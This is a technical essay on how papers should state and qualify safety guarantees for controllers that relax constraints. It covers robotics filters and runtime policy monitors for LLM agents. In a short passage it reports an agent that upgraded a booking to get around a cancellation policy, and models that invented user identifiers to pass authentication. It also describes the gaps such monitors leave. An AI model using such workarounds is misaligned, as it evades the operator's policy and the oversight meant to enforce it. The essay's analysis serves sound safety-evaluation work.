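In this example, the controller relaxes its constraints in 10% of episodes, and 40% of those episodes end in a crash. An engineer who knows both numbers can estimate the crash rate on other roads. If the same controller has to relax in 30% of episodes on a busier road, and relaxing is as dangerous there as in the test, 12% of episodes will end in a crash. The overall satisfaction rate then falls from 96% to 88%.

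### Steps, states and episodes

If each of the 100 episodes lasts about 1,000 steps and each crash lasts one step, the system was safe in 99.996% of steps. The relaxation rate also shrinks when counted by step. If the controller needs slack for 20 steps in each of the ten difficult episodes, it relaxes in 0.2% of steps but 10% of episodes.

Benchmarks often make this choice for the researcher. Safety Gymnasium is a collection of simulated robot tasks, some of which have a speed limit. According to *V-OCBF*, these tasks return a cost of 1 for every step where the robot exceeds the limit and 0 for every other step. A robot that is 1% too fast therefore gets the same cost as one at twice the limit. *V-OCBF* adds up the violations until the episode ends. If a fall ends the episode, a robot that falls early has fewer steps in which to break the limit and may look safer than one that keeps walking.

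Researchers can also count states, whether or not the system visits them. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) report both a state-level rate and an episode-level rate in *SAFEADAPT*. They train a policy on one task, retrain it on a second, and test whether it is still safe on the first. A state is safety-critical if at least one action there could lead directly to an unsafe state. The state-level rate is the share of these states in which the policy picks a safe action.

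Their tasks are small grids. In Frozen Lake the agent has to avoid holes in the ice, and in Poisoned Apple it has to collect good apples and leave the poisoned ones. One of the comparison methods, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), discourages changes to the network parameters that mattered most for the first task. The averages over ten training runs were:

| Task and retraining method | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe episodes |
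|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% |
| Poisoned Apple, ordinary retraining | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% |
| Either task, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

The two rates differ because a policy visits some states in every episode and others never. If a policy chooses badly in one of a grid's eight critical states, its state-level rate is 88%. Every episode fails if the policy's usual route passes through that state, but every episode is safe if the route avoids it.

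The episode rate better predicts what will happen in the same task from the same starting position, but the state-level rate can reveal unsafe choices in states that no episode reaches. The retrained policies in Poisoned Apple contained such choices, and a new starting position could expose them. SafeAdapt confines the network's parameters to a region where every policy provably chooses safely in every critical state, so its 100% rate does not depend on which states the episodes visit.

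The paper's definition of the episode rate is ambiguous. The text describes it as the expected share of episodes without an unsafe choice, but the formula averages over the states that the policy visits. For a six-step episode with one unsafe choice, the verbal description gives 0% and the formula gives 83%. The published results fit the verbal description. For ordinary retraining in Frozen Lake, the paper reports a mean of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.30, as one safe policy and nine unsafe ones would produce.

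### Which cases enter the count

A rate also depends on which cases the researcher leaves out. Anisimov and colleagues assume that every critical state has at least one safe action, so their state-level rate excludes the states where a safety constraint would be infeasible. This is reasonable for comparing policies, since no policy could do better in those states, but a user may still want to know how many there are.

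The number of failures also depends on when counting starts. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) count failures during training, and their method, Dyna-SAuR, had at least a hundred times fewer than the methods they compared it with. Dyna-SAuR needs an initial set of data from the real environment, and the count begins after that data is collected. The comparison is fair in this respect, because two of the other methods got the same number of uncounted steps and the third got the same data. But anyone collecting that data with a real robot would also have to deal with any failures during collection.

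A satisfaction rate also depends on the tolerance, the amount of violation that still counts as satisfaction. A small tolerance is often unavoidable because solvers return approximate answers, but its physical meaning depends on the system. For the braking car, accepting any h of at least −0.1 would count a collision at 1 m/s as a success.

The horizon is the length of time over which the system has to stay safe. Anisimov and colleagues call an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. One step is enough on a grid, where the agent can always turn away from a hole, but not for a system with inertia. If the braking car is 0.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s and each step lasts 0.1 s, coasting would count as safe because the car is still 0.2 m from the wall one step later, even if it can no longer stop in time. Eisele and colleagues define safety over a limited number of steps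 because they assume random disturbances of unlimited size, under which nobody can guarantee safety forever. Under either definition, a rate for short episodes overstates safety over longer ones, as the earlier arithmetic on steps and runs showed.

A satisfaction rate can depend as much on the starting states as on the controller. In its main driving test, *V-OCBF* reports that a simulated vehicle steered safely around a round obstacle in 98.28% of episodes. It also estimates, from more than 100,000 simulations, that the vehicle stays safe from 92.57% of all possible starting states. The obstacle has a radius of 0.2 in a square with sides of 2, so it covers 3.1% of the area. If starting positions were spread evenly over the whole square, no controller could be safe in more than 96.9% of episodes. The episodes behind the 98.28% must therefore have started from an easier selection of states.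 Neither figure is wrong, but the higher one alone does not show that about one starting state in 13 led to a collision.

### Many collisions, few infeasible problems

Some papers report how often the safety computation had no solution. This infeasibility rate is not a measure of danger. The clearest evidence is from Kim's simulations of a robot crossing a 10 m by 10 m area with ten round obstacles. The robot can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², like the braking car. For each combination of speed limit and barrier gain, Kim ran 100 trials with random starting positions and goals. The filter applied the barrier condition twice, with the same gain both times.

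Kim also tested a naive alternative without a barrier function. It requires only that the robot's predicted position two time steps ahead, or 0.02 s, be clear of obstacles. Each cell gives the collision rate followed by the infeasibility rate, in percent:

| Constraint | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, gain 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Barrier, gain 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
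| Barrier, gain 3 | 0 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 33 / 4 | 32 / 6 | 30 / 5 |
| Barrier, gain 4 | 17 / 0 | 68 / 1 | 68 / 4 | 63 / 5 | 60 / 8 |
| Barrier, gain 5 | 50 / 1 | 80 / 1 | 82 / 2 | 77 / 2 | 74 / 7 |
| Naive two-step constraint | 87 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 88 / 0 |

The worst barrier setting had a collision rate of 82% and an infeasibility rate of 2%. The naive constraint did worse, with collisions in 87% to 93% of trials and no reported infeasibility. The infeasibility rate also doesn't rank the settings correctly. With a gain of 3, speed limits of 2 and 5 m/s led to almost the same number of collisions, but the infeasibility rates were 0% and 5%.

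The naive constraint fails because it reacts too late. In 0.02 s, full braking changes the robot's predicted position by only a millimetre. At 1 m/s the constraint therefore has no effect until the robot is about 2 cm from the obstacle, but the robot needs 10 cm to stop. At 5 m/s it takes effect at about 10 cm, but the robot needs 2.5 m to stop. Until then every optimisation problem has a solution, which is usually for the robot to carry on as before. Robots whose controller sets the velocity directly can stop at once, and Kim recorded no collisions or infeasibility for them under either constraint.

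Kim does not define the infeasibility rate, which limits what can be concluded from these numbers. If it is the share of trials with at least one infeasible step, at least 80 of the 82 collisions at the worst setting happened in trials where the QP always had a solution. But it could also be the share of trials that stopped because of infeasibility, with trials that ended in a collision counted separately. The naive constraint suggests the second definition, because a robot heading straight for an obstacle can no longer satisfy that constraint in the last 0.02 s before impact, so a count of every infeasible step should not be zero. Under either definition, infeasibility is a poor warning of a collision, because it can appear long after it is too late for the robot to stop.

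A filter can also be infeasible when the system is in no danger. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (2026) gives the example of a point mass that has to stay between −1 and 1. Its safe set consists of states from which a backup controller keeps the mass within these limits. The filter checks 42 conditions along the backup's simulated path, and with simple choices of α, no input satisfied all of them at some points in the safe set. The paper then switches to an optimal-decay filter, in which the optimiser chooses how fast h may fall. An infeasibility count for the first filter would have included states from which the backup could still keep the mass safe.

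For many relaxed designs, the infeasibility rate is zero by construction. The softened predictive filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger analyse has a solution even when the predicted states violate the constraints. In Dyna-SAuR, a learned network draws a dividing line through the set of possible actions in each state, and the filter allows the actions on one side. Eisele and colleagues define the line so that it always cuts through the set, which means the filter can never forbid every action. If the action is a number between −1 and 1, a very strict filter might allow only values above 0.98. Defining the line this way makes training easier, but the filter then allows some action even in states from which failure is certain. Dyna-SAuR had occasional failures, at most one per training run when balancing a pole on a cart.

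### What recent papers report about relaxing

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, publish unusually detailed figures. Their filter, UPSi, predicts the system's motion with several neural networks and accepts a plan only where the networks are sufficiently certain. They compare it with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also relies on neural networks but lacks this requirement. The filter rate is the share of steps in which the filter changed the proposed action, and the ranges run from the lowest to the highest of eight training runs:

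| Measure | Filter | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible steps in training | UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Infeasible steps in training | XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Filter rate in evaluation | UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Filter rate in evaluation | XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |

UPSi intervened more often and failed to find a solution less often. A separate plot shows that it also had fewer constraint violations in training. But a larger gain in feasibility didn't always come with a larger gain in safety. UPSi reduced infeasible steps 13-fold on the pendulum and by only about a third on the drone, yet Frauenknecht and colleagues report a larger safety improvement on the cartpole and the drone than on the pendulum.

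According to the appendix, UPSi's constraints already contain heavily penalised slack, so the infeasible steps are those in which the solver found no answer even to the softened problem. The table doesn't report how often the slack was positive, and the true relaxation rate could be much higher than 0.75%. After an infeasible step, UPSi follows its previous plan, but once that plan runs out, it applies the learned policy's action without any filtering. The infeasibility rate combines both cases, though their risks are very different.

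Finally, the standard for a feasible plan differs between tasks. The filter surrounds each plan with a margin for random disturbances, sized to contain the predicted state with a chosen probability, which is 95% for the cartpole and 40% for the drone. A smaller margin makes the problem easier to solve, so the drone's lower infeasibility rate does not show that its plans were safer. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that such simplifications break the formal guarantees of their theory. They also point out that an agent may behave nearly as it would have without the filter even at a high filter rate, since a changed action may be almost identical to the original.

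*V-OCBF* reports much less about relaxing its constraint. The main text presents a QP with a hard barrier condition. The slack appears only in the appendix, which states that it "remains close to zero" in the experiments and that the filter rarely becomes infeasible. The appendix gives no rate, maximum slack or penalty weight. Because the penalty on slack is quadratic, some slack is likely whenever the filter corrects an action. "Close to zero" could therefore describe a tiny relaxation in most corrections or a large one in a few crashes.

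The difference matters because *V-OCBF* did have failures. A rate of 98.28% means between eight and nine unsafe episodes in 500. When the filter used the vehicle's true dynamics instead of a learned model, 99.52% of episodes were safe, or between two and three unsafe episodes in 500. Errors in the learned model therefore seem to explain most of the failures. The rest could come from errors in the barrier, from slack or from the simulation's time steps, and logging the slack in the failed episodes would have narrowed this down. The paper describes its barrier as not formally verified.

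Logging slack would take little extra work, since the optimiser already calculates it at every step. The supervisor in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* already uses it. For one of the shields discussed earlier, Brorholt and colleagues plot how often the shield had to use its exception.

These examples don't show how common either practice is. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, warn that slack can conceal systematic model error and that its use needs monitoring, but they don't count how many papers report it, and no other survey appears to have done so. Even the number of methods that use slack is uncertain. Kushwaha and Biron state that most barrier-based approaches use a relaxed QP, but they classify nine works under QP filters with hard constraints and only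 two under slack.

Kushwaha and Biron also conclude that results generally can't be compared directly across papers, because the benchmarks, constraints and metrics differ too much. Where benchmarks overlap, they find violation rates at or near zero for filters with hard constraints and about 1% to 10% for methods that only shape the reward. They suggest adopting Safe-Control-Gym, a set of simulated carts and quadrotors with built-in constraints and disturbances. A shared benchmark would standardize the tasks and constraints, but researchers would still have to agree to report any relaxation of those constraints.

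### How much a finite test can support

A rate of 100% in a test does not mean that the true failure probability is zero. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
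|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Kim notes that robot demonstrations typically rely on 10 to 100 trials, which corresponds to the first two rows. In Kim's own results, 11 barrier settings had no collisions, but each could still have a collision probability of up to 3%. One collision is enough to prove a setting invalid, but Kim states that the absence of collisions does not prove these settings valid.

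The same method applies when some runs fail. In the opening example, four crashes in 100 episodes give an upper bound of 8.9%, more than twice the measured 4%. The crash rate after relaxing is far less certain, because it comes from only ten episodes. The measured rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%.

The bound holds only for independent runs, so the researcher has to decide what counts as one run. Successive steps of an episode are not independent, so 100,000 safe steps from 100 episodes are closer to 100 observations than to 100,000. If a policy always picks the same action in the same state, and the grid and starting position never change, every episode of Poisoned Apple is identical and repeating it adds no information. The independent cases are then the ten training runs. All ten ordinarily retrained policies completed the task safely, which gives an upper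 bound of 26% on the probability that another round of retraining produces an unsafe policy.

Tuning weakens the bound further. A controller with a true failure probability of 3% has about a 5% chance of passing a 100-run test without a failure. If an engineer tries 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is 62%. The bound is valid only if the engineer chooses the controller before testing it on new runs.

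Like the PAC bounds discussed earlier, a satisfaction rate covers only the conditions of the test. Kim's figures apply to ten stationary obstacles of one size and a robot that brakes as well as the model predicts.

Relaxation rates show where a test provides little evidence. Suppose a controller completes 500 episodes without a crash but needed slack in only two of them. The upper bound on its overall crash probability is 0.6%, but the bound for episodes that need slack is 78%, because it rests on only two successes. If the controller moves to a place where it needs slack every day, the 78% bound is the relevant one. To tighten that bound, the engineer has to start test episodes in states where the hard constraint is infeasible and report their results separately.

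## What a guarantee statement should contain

A guarantee statement would put a controller's theorem, relaxation rate and record of violations in one place, because a reader needs all three to judge how far to trust the controller. Papers often spread them over an abstract, an appendix and a plot, and some leave one out.

Kim offers a good starting point with three recommendations for authors:

- Specify the safe set, the domain on which the claim holds, and whether it applies in continuous time or to a computer that acts at intervals.
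- Call a function a candidate until someone has verified it, and don't invoke the barrier theorem before then.
- Show that some input within the real limits satisfies the barrier condition throughout the domain.

Kim is responding to papers that state their theory for a general class of systems but test it only on robots that can stop instantly. Authors who followed the recommendations would have to report that mismatch.

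The recommendations do not cover cases where the third check fails. Many controllers use slack or a fallback because nobody has completed that check, and their guarantee statements need additional entries.

### What the proof covers

The statement should begin with the property in physical terms and the safe set used in the proof. For the braking car, the property is that it never hits the wall, and the safe set is h ≥ 0, where h accounts for the braking distance. If the designer gave only the constraint p ≥ 0, a reader would think a car 0.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s was safe, although it is certain to crash. This entry should also include how long the claim holds and the interval between control updates. For example, the high-gain filter with γ = 20 was safe in continuous time but not with updates every 0.1 s.

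Whether the claim is true also depends on which states it covers. Suppose the designer applies the barrier condition twice with κ = 1.6, which gives u + 3.2v + 2.56p ≥ 0. Within the set this condition protects, it never requires more than 1.6|v| of braking, which brakes of 5 m/s² can always supply at speeds up to 3 m/s. At 4 m/s and 2.5 m from the wall, the condition requires 6.4 m/s², so the QP has no solution, although the car needs only 1.6 m to stop. The guarantee is false without a speed limit, so the statement has to include the 3 m/s limit and explain what enforces it.

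Each assumption about the model, the disturbances and the input limits should carry a label: proved, tested or assumed. For the car, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| h meets the barrier condition at every covered state with brakes of 5 m/s² | Proved |
| The brakes deliver 5 m/s² | Tested on dry asphalt, assumed elsewhere |
| The wall does not move | Assumed |
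| The solver answers within every control cycle | Tested, with the longest time recorded |
| The filter's output varies smoothly enough for the barrier theorem | Assumed |

The second row would alert a reader to the wet road that makes the car crash. The last row draws on Kim's point that a QP's output can jump when a different constraint becomes active. Krasowski and colleagues require the model behind a hard guarantee to cover everything relevant to safety and to overestimate both the system's random variation and the designers' uncertainty about the system. The labels show how much of this the designers have done.

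### When the constraint is infeasible

A guarantee statement should name the constraint that has slack, give the form and weight of the penalty, and list the fallbacks in the order they take over. Readers can't infer these details from a headline claim. *V-OCBF*, for example, describes its slack only in an appendix.

Next, the designers should state what they can still prove after the controller relaxes its constraints. If they can prove that the system stays in an enlarged set, they should give the set's size in metres or radians and show that the slack limit holds throughout it. For the pendulum with a weak motor, the largest slack inside the safe set suggested a maximum lean of 1.5 radians, but the smallest slack limit that held throughout its own enlarged set allowed 2.65 radians. If nobody has proved anything, the entry should be "nothing". In the states that Pranger and Könighofer call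 dangerous, their shield allows the least risky actions with no limit on the risk. Stating this would have contradicted their claim that the shield always enforces its threshold.

Any probability needs a description of what it covers, such as one step, one run, a whole training process or the choice of test data. Mestres and colleagues do this well by stating that their probability covers all policy updates together. They also point out that a designer can tighten the constraint in advance by the amount of violation their theorem allows, and so meet the original limit with the same probability.

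### Measurements and conditions of use

The designers should report how often the controller relaxed the constraints, by step and by episode, and the largest slack. They should count solver failures separately from steps with positive slack.

A guarantee statement should also include the number of violations of the original constraint over all runs, with a confidence bound. In the earlier example of 100 episodes, this would be four crashes, with an upper bound of 8.9% on the crash rate.

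The last entry lists what would void the claim during use and how the operators would notice. For the car, the list would include a wet road, worn brakes, a higher speed limit and a moving obstacle. For a system whose proof or test covers one particular policy, it would include any further training. Fallbacks need such conditions too. The Cruise car's pull-over manoeuvre, for example, is safe only if nobody is under the car. Writing that condition down shows the engineers that the system needs a way to detect a person there.

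### Safety cases and Guaranteed Safe AI

A guarantee statement could serve as one piece of evidence in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement (2023), in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. UL 4600 is its standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision.

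UL 4600 covers much more of what happens after deployment than Kim's recommendations do. It includes responses to abnormal conditions, such as operation outside the conditions engineers designed the vehicle for. It also uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements of whether the safety case's assumptions still hold in the field. A relaxation rate would be a useful indicator. If a car's filter needed slack in 10% of test episodes but needs it in 30% on the road, the engineers can investigate before a crash happens.

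The standard, UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Design teams are expected to add to its lists whatever matters for their own vehicle. Whether a safety case covers relaxed constraints in any detail may therefore depend on the team that writes it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe system needs a world model that describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and be conservative where feasible, but it doesn't have to be complete.

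This definition is strict about assumptions because the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, but it doesn't specify what the system must do when reality departs from that model. For example, a car could meet the definition with a valid proof that assumes its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², but the proof would not cover the car's behaviour on a wet road unless the world model included wet roads.

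Critics concentrate on the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into analysing threats directly. Andrew Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and is extremely sceptical that it will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One of the proposal's co-authors maintains, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that formal verification is critically important for AI safety.

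Labelling the assumptions would make this disagreement easier to settle in a particular case. For a braking car, the world model mostly describes tyres, brakes and road surface, which engineers can test. For a system that advises governments, most rows of the same table would be labelled "assumed". The proof could be equally rigorous in both cases, but it would deserve much less weight in the second.

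### Two claims to rewrite

In the abstract of the RL-CBF paper, Cheng and colleagues write that their algorithm guarantees safety with high probability during learning, whichever learning algorithm it uses.

The second concerns a language-model agent, a program in which a language model completes tasks by calling software tools, for example to look up and cancel airline bookings. The constraint here is a company's policy. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, claim "a hard conformance guarantee regardless of model capability or task complexity". Their system works in three stages:

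- A language model translates the written policy into logical rules about tool calls, and people check and complete them. One rule is that before the agent cancels a booking, a tool must have confirmed that the customer has not yet flown any part of it.
- The agent writes a plan, and an automated verifier checks that every path through it obeys the rules. If the plan fails, the agent can try again up to eight times. After that, it proceeds with the best partly verified plan.
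- While the agent works, a monitor compares each proposed tool call with the log of earlier calls and blocks it if it would break a rule. The agent can depart from its plan, but it can't bypass the monitor.

The hard guarantee depends on the monitor. In tests on 50 airline tasks with verified plans but no monitor, 80% of tasks had no violations with one language model and 58% had none with another. With the monitor, no task had a violation with either model.

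| Element | RL-CBF (pendulum task) | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The pendulum stays within 1 radian of upright at every time step | The log of tool calls obeys 24, 33 or 41 rules, depending on the benchmark |
| Starting states | Inside the safe set | An empty log, at the start of a task |
| Assumptions | Some controller can keep the system in the safe set (assumed); the dynamics are deterministic (assumed); the error bars contain the true dynamics (estimated from data) | The rules express the policy (checked by hand); tools behave as described (assumed in the proof, checked after each call) |
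| Infeasible case | Slack on the barrier condition, with a penalty weight of about 10¹² | The monitor blocks the call; a partly verified plan replaces a verified one |
| Still guaranteed | The larger set h ≥ −ε/η, if slack stays below ε throughout it, which nobody checked | Bans on particular calls still hold; duties to make a call may not |
| Probability | At least 1 − δ, for one step | None |
| Relaxation | No figures | 3 of 68 planning turns ended without a verified plan, for one model on one benchmark; no count of blocked calls |
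| Violations | None reported in training; no confidence bound | None in 207 tasks for each of four models, judged by the same rules; upper bound 1.4% per model |
| Void if | The system changes faster than the algorithm relearns it | A rule is wrong or missing, or a tool changes |

### What changes in the RL-CBF claim

The rewritten claim would be: "If its error bars are correct, RL-CBF keeps a system with deterministic dynamics in its safe set with probability at least 1 − δ at each step with zero slack. When slack is positive, we have no verified limit on how far outside the set the system can go. In two simulated tasks, the system never left the set during training, but we did not report slack."

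Like the original guarantee, the softened one does not depend on the learning algorithm, because the filter treats every proposed action the same way.

The table also shows a mismatch between theory and simulation in the car-following task. Cheng and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics in their theory, but their simulation adds random noise to every car's acceleration. The Gaussian process can learn the average behaviour, but its error bars for the dynamics do not cover the new noise at each step. The absence of collisions is therefore good experimental evidence, but it does not follow from the theorem.

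Cheng and colleagues also write that safety is guaranteed with probability 1 when there is no uncertainty about the dynamics. This guarantee also requires zero slack. The car 0.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s crashes even if the filter's model of its dynamics is exact.

### What changes in the Soteria claim

Soteria's guarantee is stronger than RL-CBF's in one respect. Rules that only forbid calls never become infeasible, because the monitor can always enforce them by allowing no call.

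A monitor cannot enforce a duty by blocking an action, because the violation is an omission. For example, one rule for file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A fully verified plan includes this step, but the agent may depart from the plan, and the monitor then detects the omission only when the task ends. Some bans also depend on a tool's result, so the monitor can finish checking them only after the tool has run.

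He and colleagues measure violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the monitor works as designed, but it can't reveal a rule that is wrong or missing. They report that they corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results, but they don't give the number of corrections. This was a sensible precaution, but it also shows that the first version of the rules did not match the written policy.

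One of the paper's own examples shows how a gap could remain. An agent without a monitor upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround the policy does not permit. One of Soteria's two cancellation rules requires the check for flown segments, and the other accepts any booking that a lookup shows to be in business class. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and checked for flown segments would satisfy both. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in tests of other safety checks, where models invented user identifiers to get past authentication.

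The rewritten claim would read, "If our rules and tool descriptions are correct, Soteria blocks every tool call that it can recognise in advance as breaking a rule. It cannot force the agent to make a required call. We found no rule violations in 207 tasks with any of four models. We did not separately count violations of the written policy."

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports 100% conformance for a system called Agent-C. Before each tool call, a solver checks whether some continuation of the log could still satisfy every rule. If the model finds no acceptable call within its budget, the system records an error and lets the model try again. If the model tries to finish before completing a required action, the run ends in an error state.

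The final theorem covers only runs that end in the safe state, which a run reaches only after the solver confirms that the log satisfies the rules. The share of runs that end in error would therefore be an important part of the guarantee statement, but the published results do not include it. The solver's check can also pass because a continuation exists in logic, even if no real tool would produce it, for example when a file must be closed and the closing tool has failed. The system can then reach a point from which it cannot meet its rules, as a robot can when its rules are satisfiable but not realizable.

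Kamath and colleagues also assume that nothing else changes the tools' data while the agent works. This would be hard to ensure in an airline's booking system, where other staff and customers change the same records. In their tests with malicious users, Agent-C caused no harm in 17 scenarios per benchmark. If those scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm for each benchmark is 16%.

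### Objections to fuller disclosure

If the optimiser never used slack and the barrier function was valid, the controller behaved exactly like one with a hard constraint, so the original theorem applies to the recorded runs. Future runs may still need slack. After 500 independent runs without it, the controller could still need slack in up to 0.6% of runs under the same conditions, and in far more under others. A guarantee statement should therefore say "no slack in 500 runs, upper bound 0.6%" instead of just "no slack", so that readers can see how much testing supports it.

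Length is a more serious problem. Few people will read a nine-row table for every controller, and an abstract has no room for one. The abstract can still state the most important condition. For a filter with a valid barrier function and an exact penalty whose weight is known to be large enough, "guarantees safety whenever the constraint is feasible" is short and accurate. The rest can go in a table in the main text. Warnings can also be brief. Mestres and colleagues state, in the same list of contributions that announces their robot experiments, that the experiments do not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

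A third objection is that disclosure rewards people who measure nothing. *V-OCBF* remarks that slack stays close to zero, while the paper on UPSi reports infeasibility rates. A hurried reader may prefer the remark, although the rates are far more informative. The remedy is to require an entry in every row and to treat "not measured" as unknown, not zero. But an author who reports a high rate still takes a risk if competitors don't report theirs, so journals, benchmark organisers or regulators would have to impose the requirement.

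The strongest objection is that a relaxed controller can be safer than one that stops. Kushwaha and Biron list infeasibility and deadlock (a system getting stuck) as open problems for barrier filters with hard constraints. Slack can also make an unavoidable crash less severe, so a rule that discouraged slack would make such crashes worse.

This is a good reason to use slack, and designers can still do so under a guarantee statement as long as they report what the controller does and how well it works. Whether relaxing is better than stopping also depends on the system. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but an airline's agent can usually refuse a refund and pass the customer to a person. Even there, refusing can reduce the number of tasks completed. On Soteria's file and terminal tasks, the strongest model completed 30.2% of tasks without a monitor, though fewer than half of those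 were free of violations. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, all without violations. Designers who believe their relaxed controller is safer can test it against the alternative from states where the hard constraint is infeasible, and report both results.

### When to use the word "guarantee"

One could reserve "guarantee" for controllers that never relax their constraint. Most readers take the word to mean that something will always happen, and far more people read a paper's abstract than its theorem. The existing categories can also cause confusion about controllers with slack. Krasowski and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning into methods with soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. A controller with slack has a hard guarantee for a larger set if its slack has a proven limit. Without such a limit, it is closer to a soft constraint whenever the slack is positive.

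Banning the word "guarantee" completely would go too far. A proof that a pendulum never leans more than 1.5 radians is a real guarantee, even if the designers originally wanted a limit of 1 radian. So is a proven limit on the probability of a crash. A ban might also tempt authors to leave slack out of their descriptions, since they could not use the word if they admitted to it.

A guarantee statement should specify what is guaranteed. An unqualified "guarantees safety" should mean the designers have proved that the controller always satisfies the original constraint under the stated assumptions. A controller that relaxes the constraint can guarantee something more specific, such as a maximum lean, a maximum impact speed or a return to the safe set. If nobody has proved such a guarantee, "reduces violations" is accurate, and the measured violation rates can show by how much.
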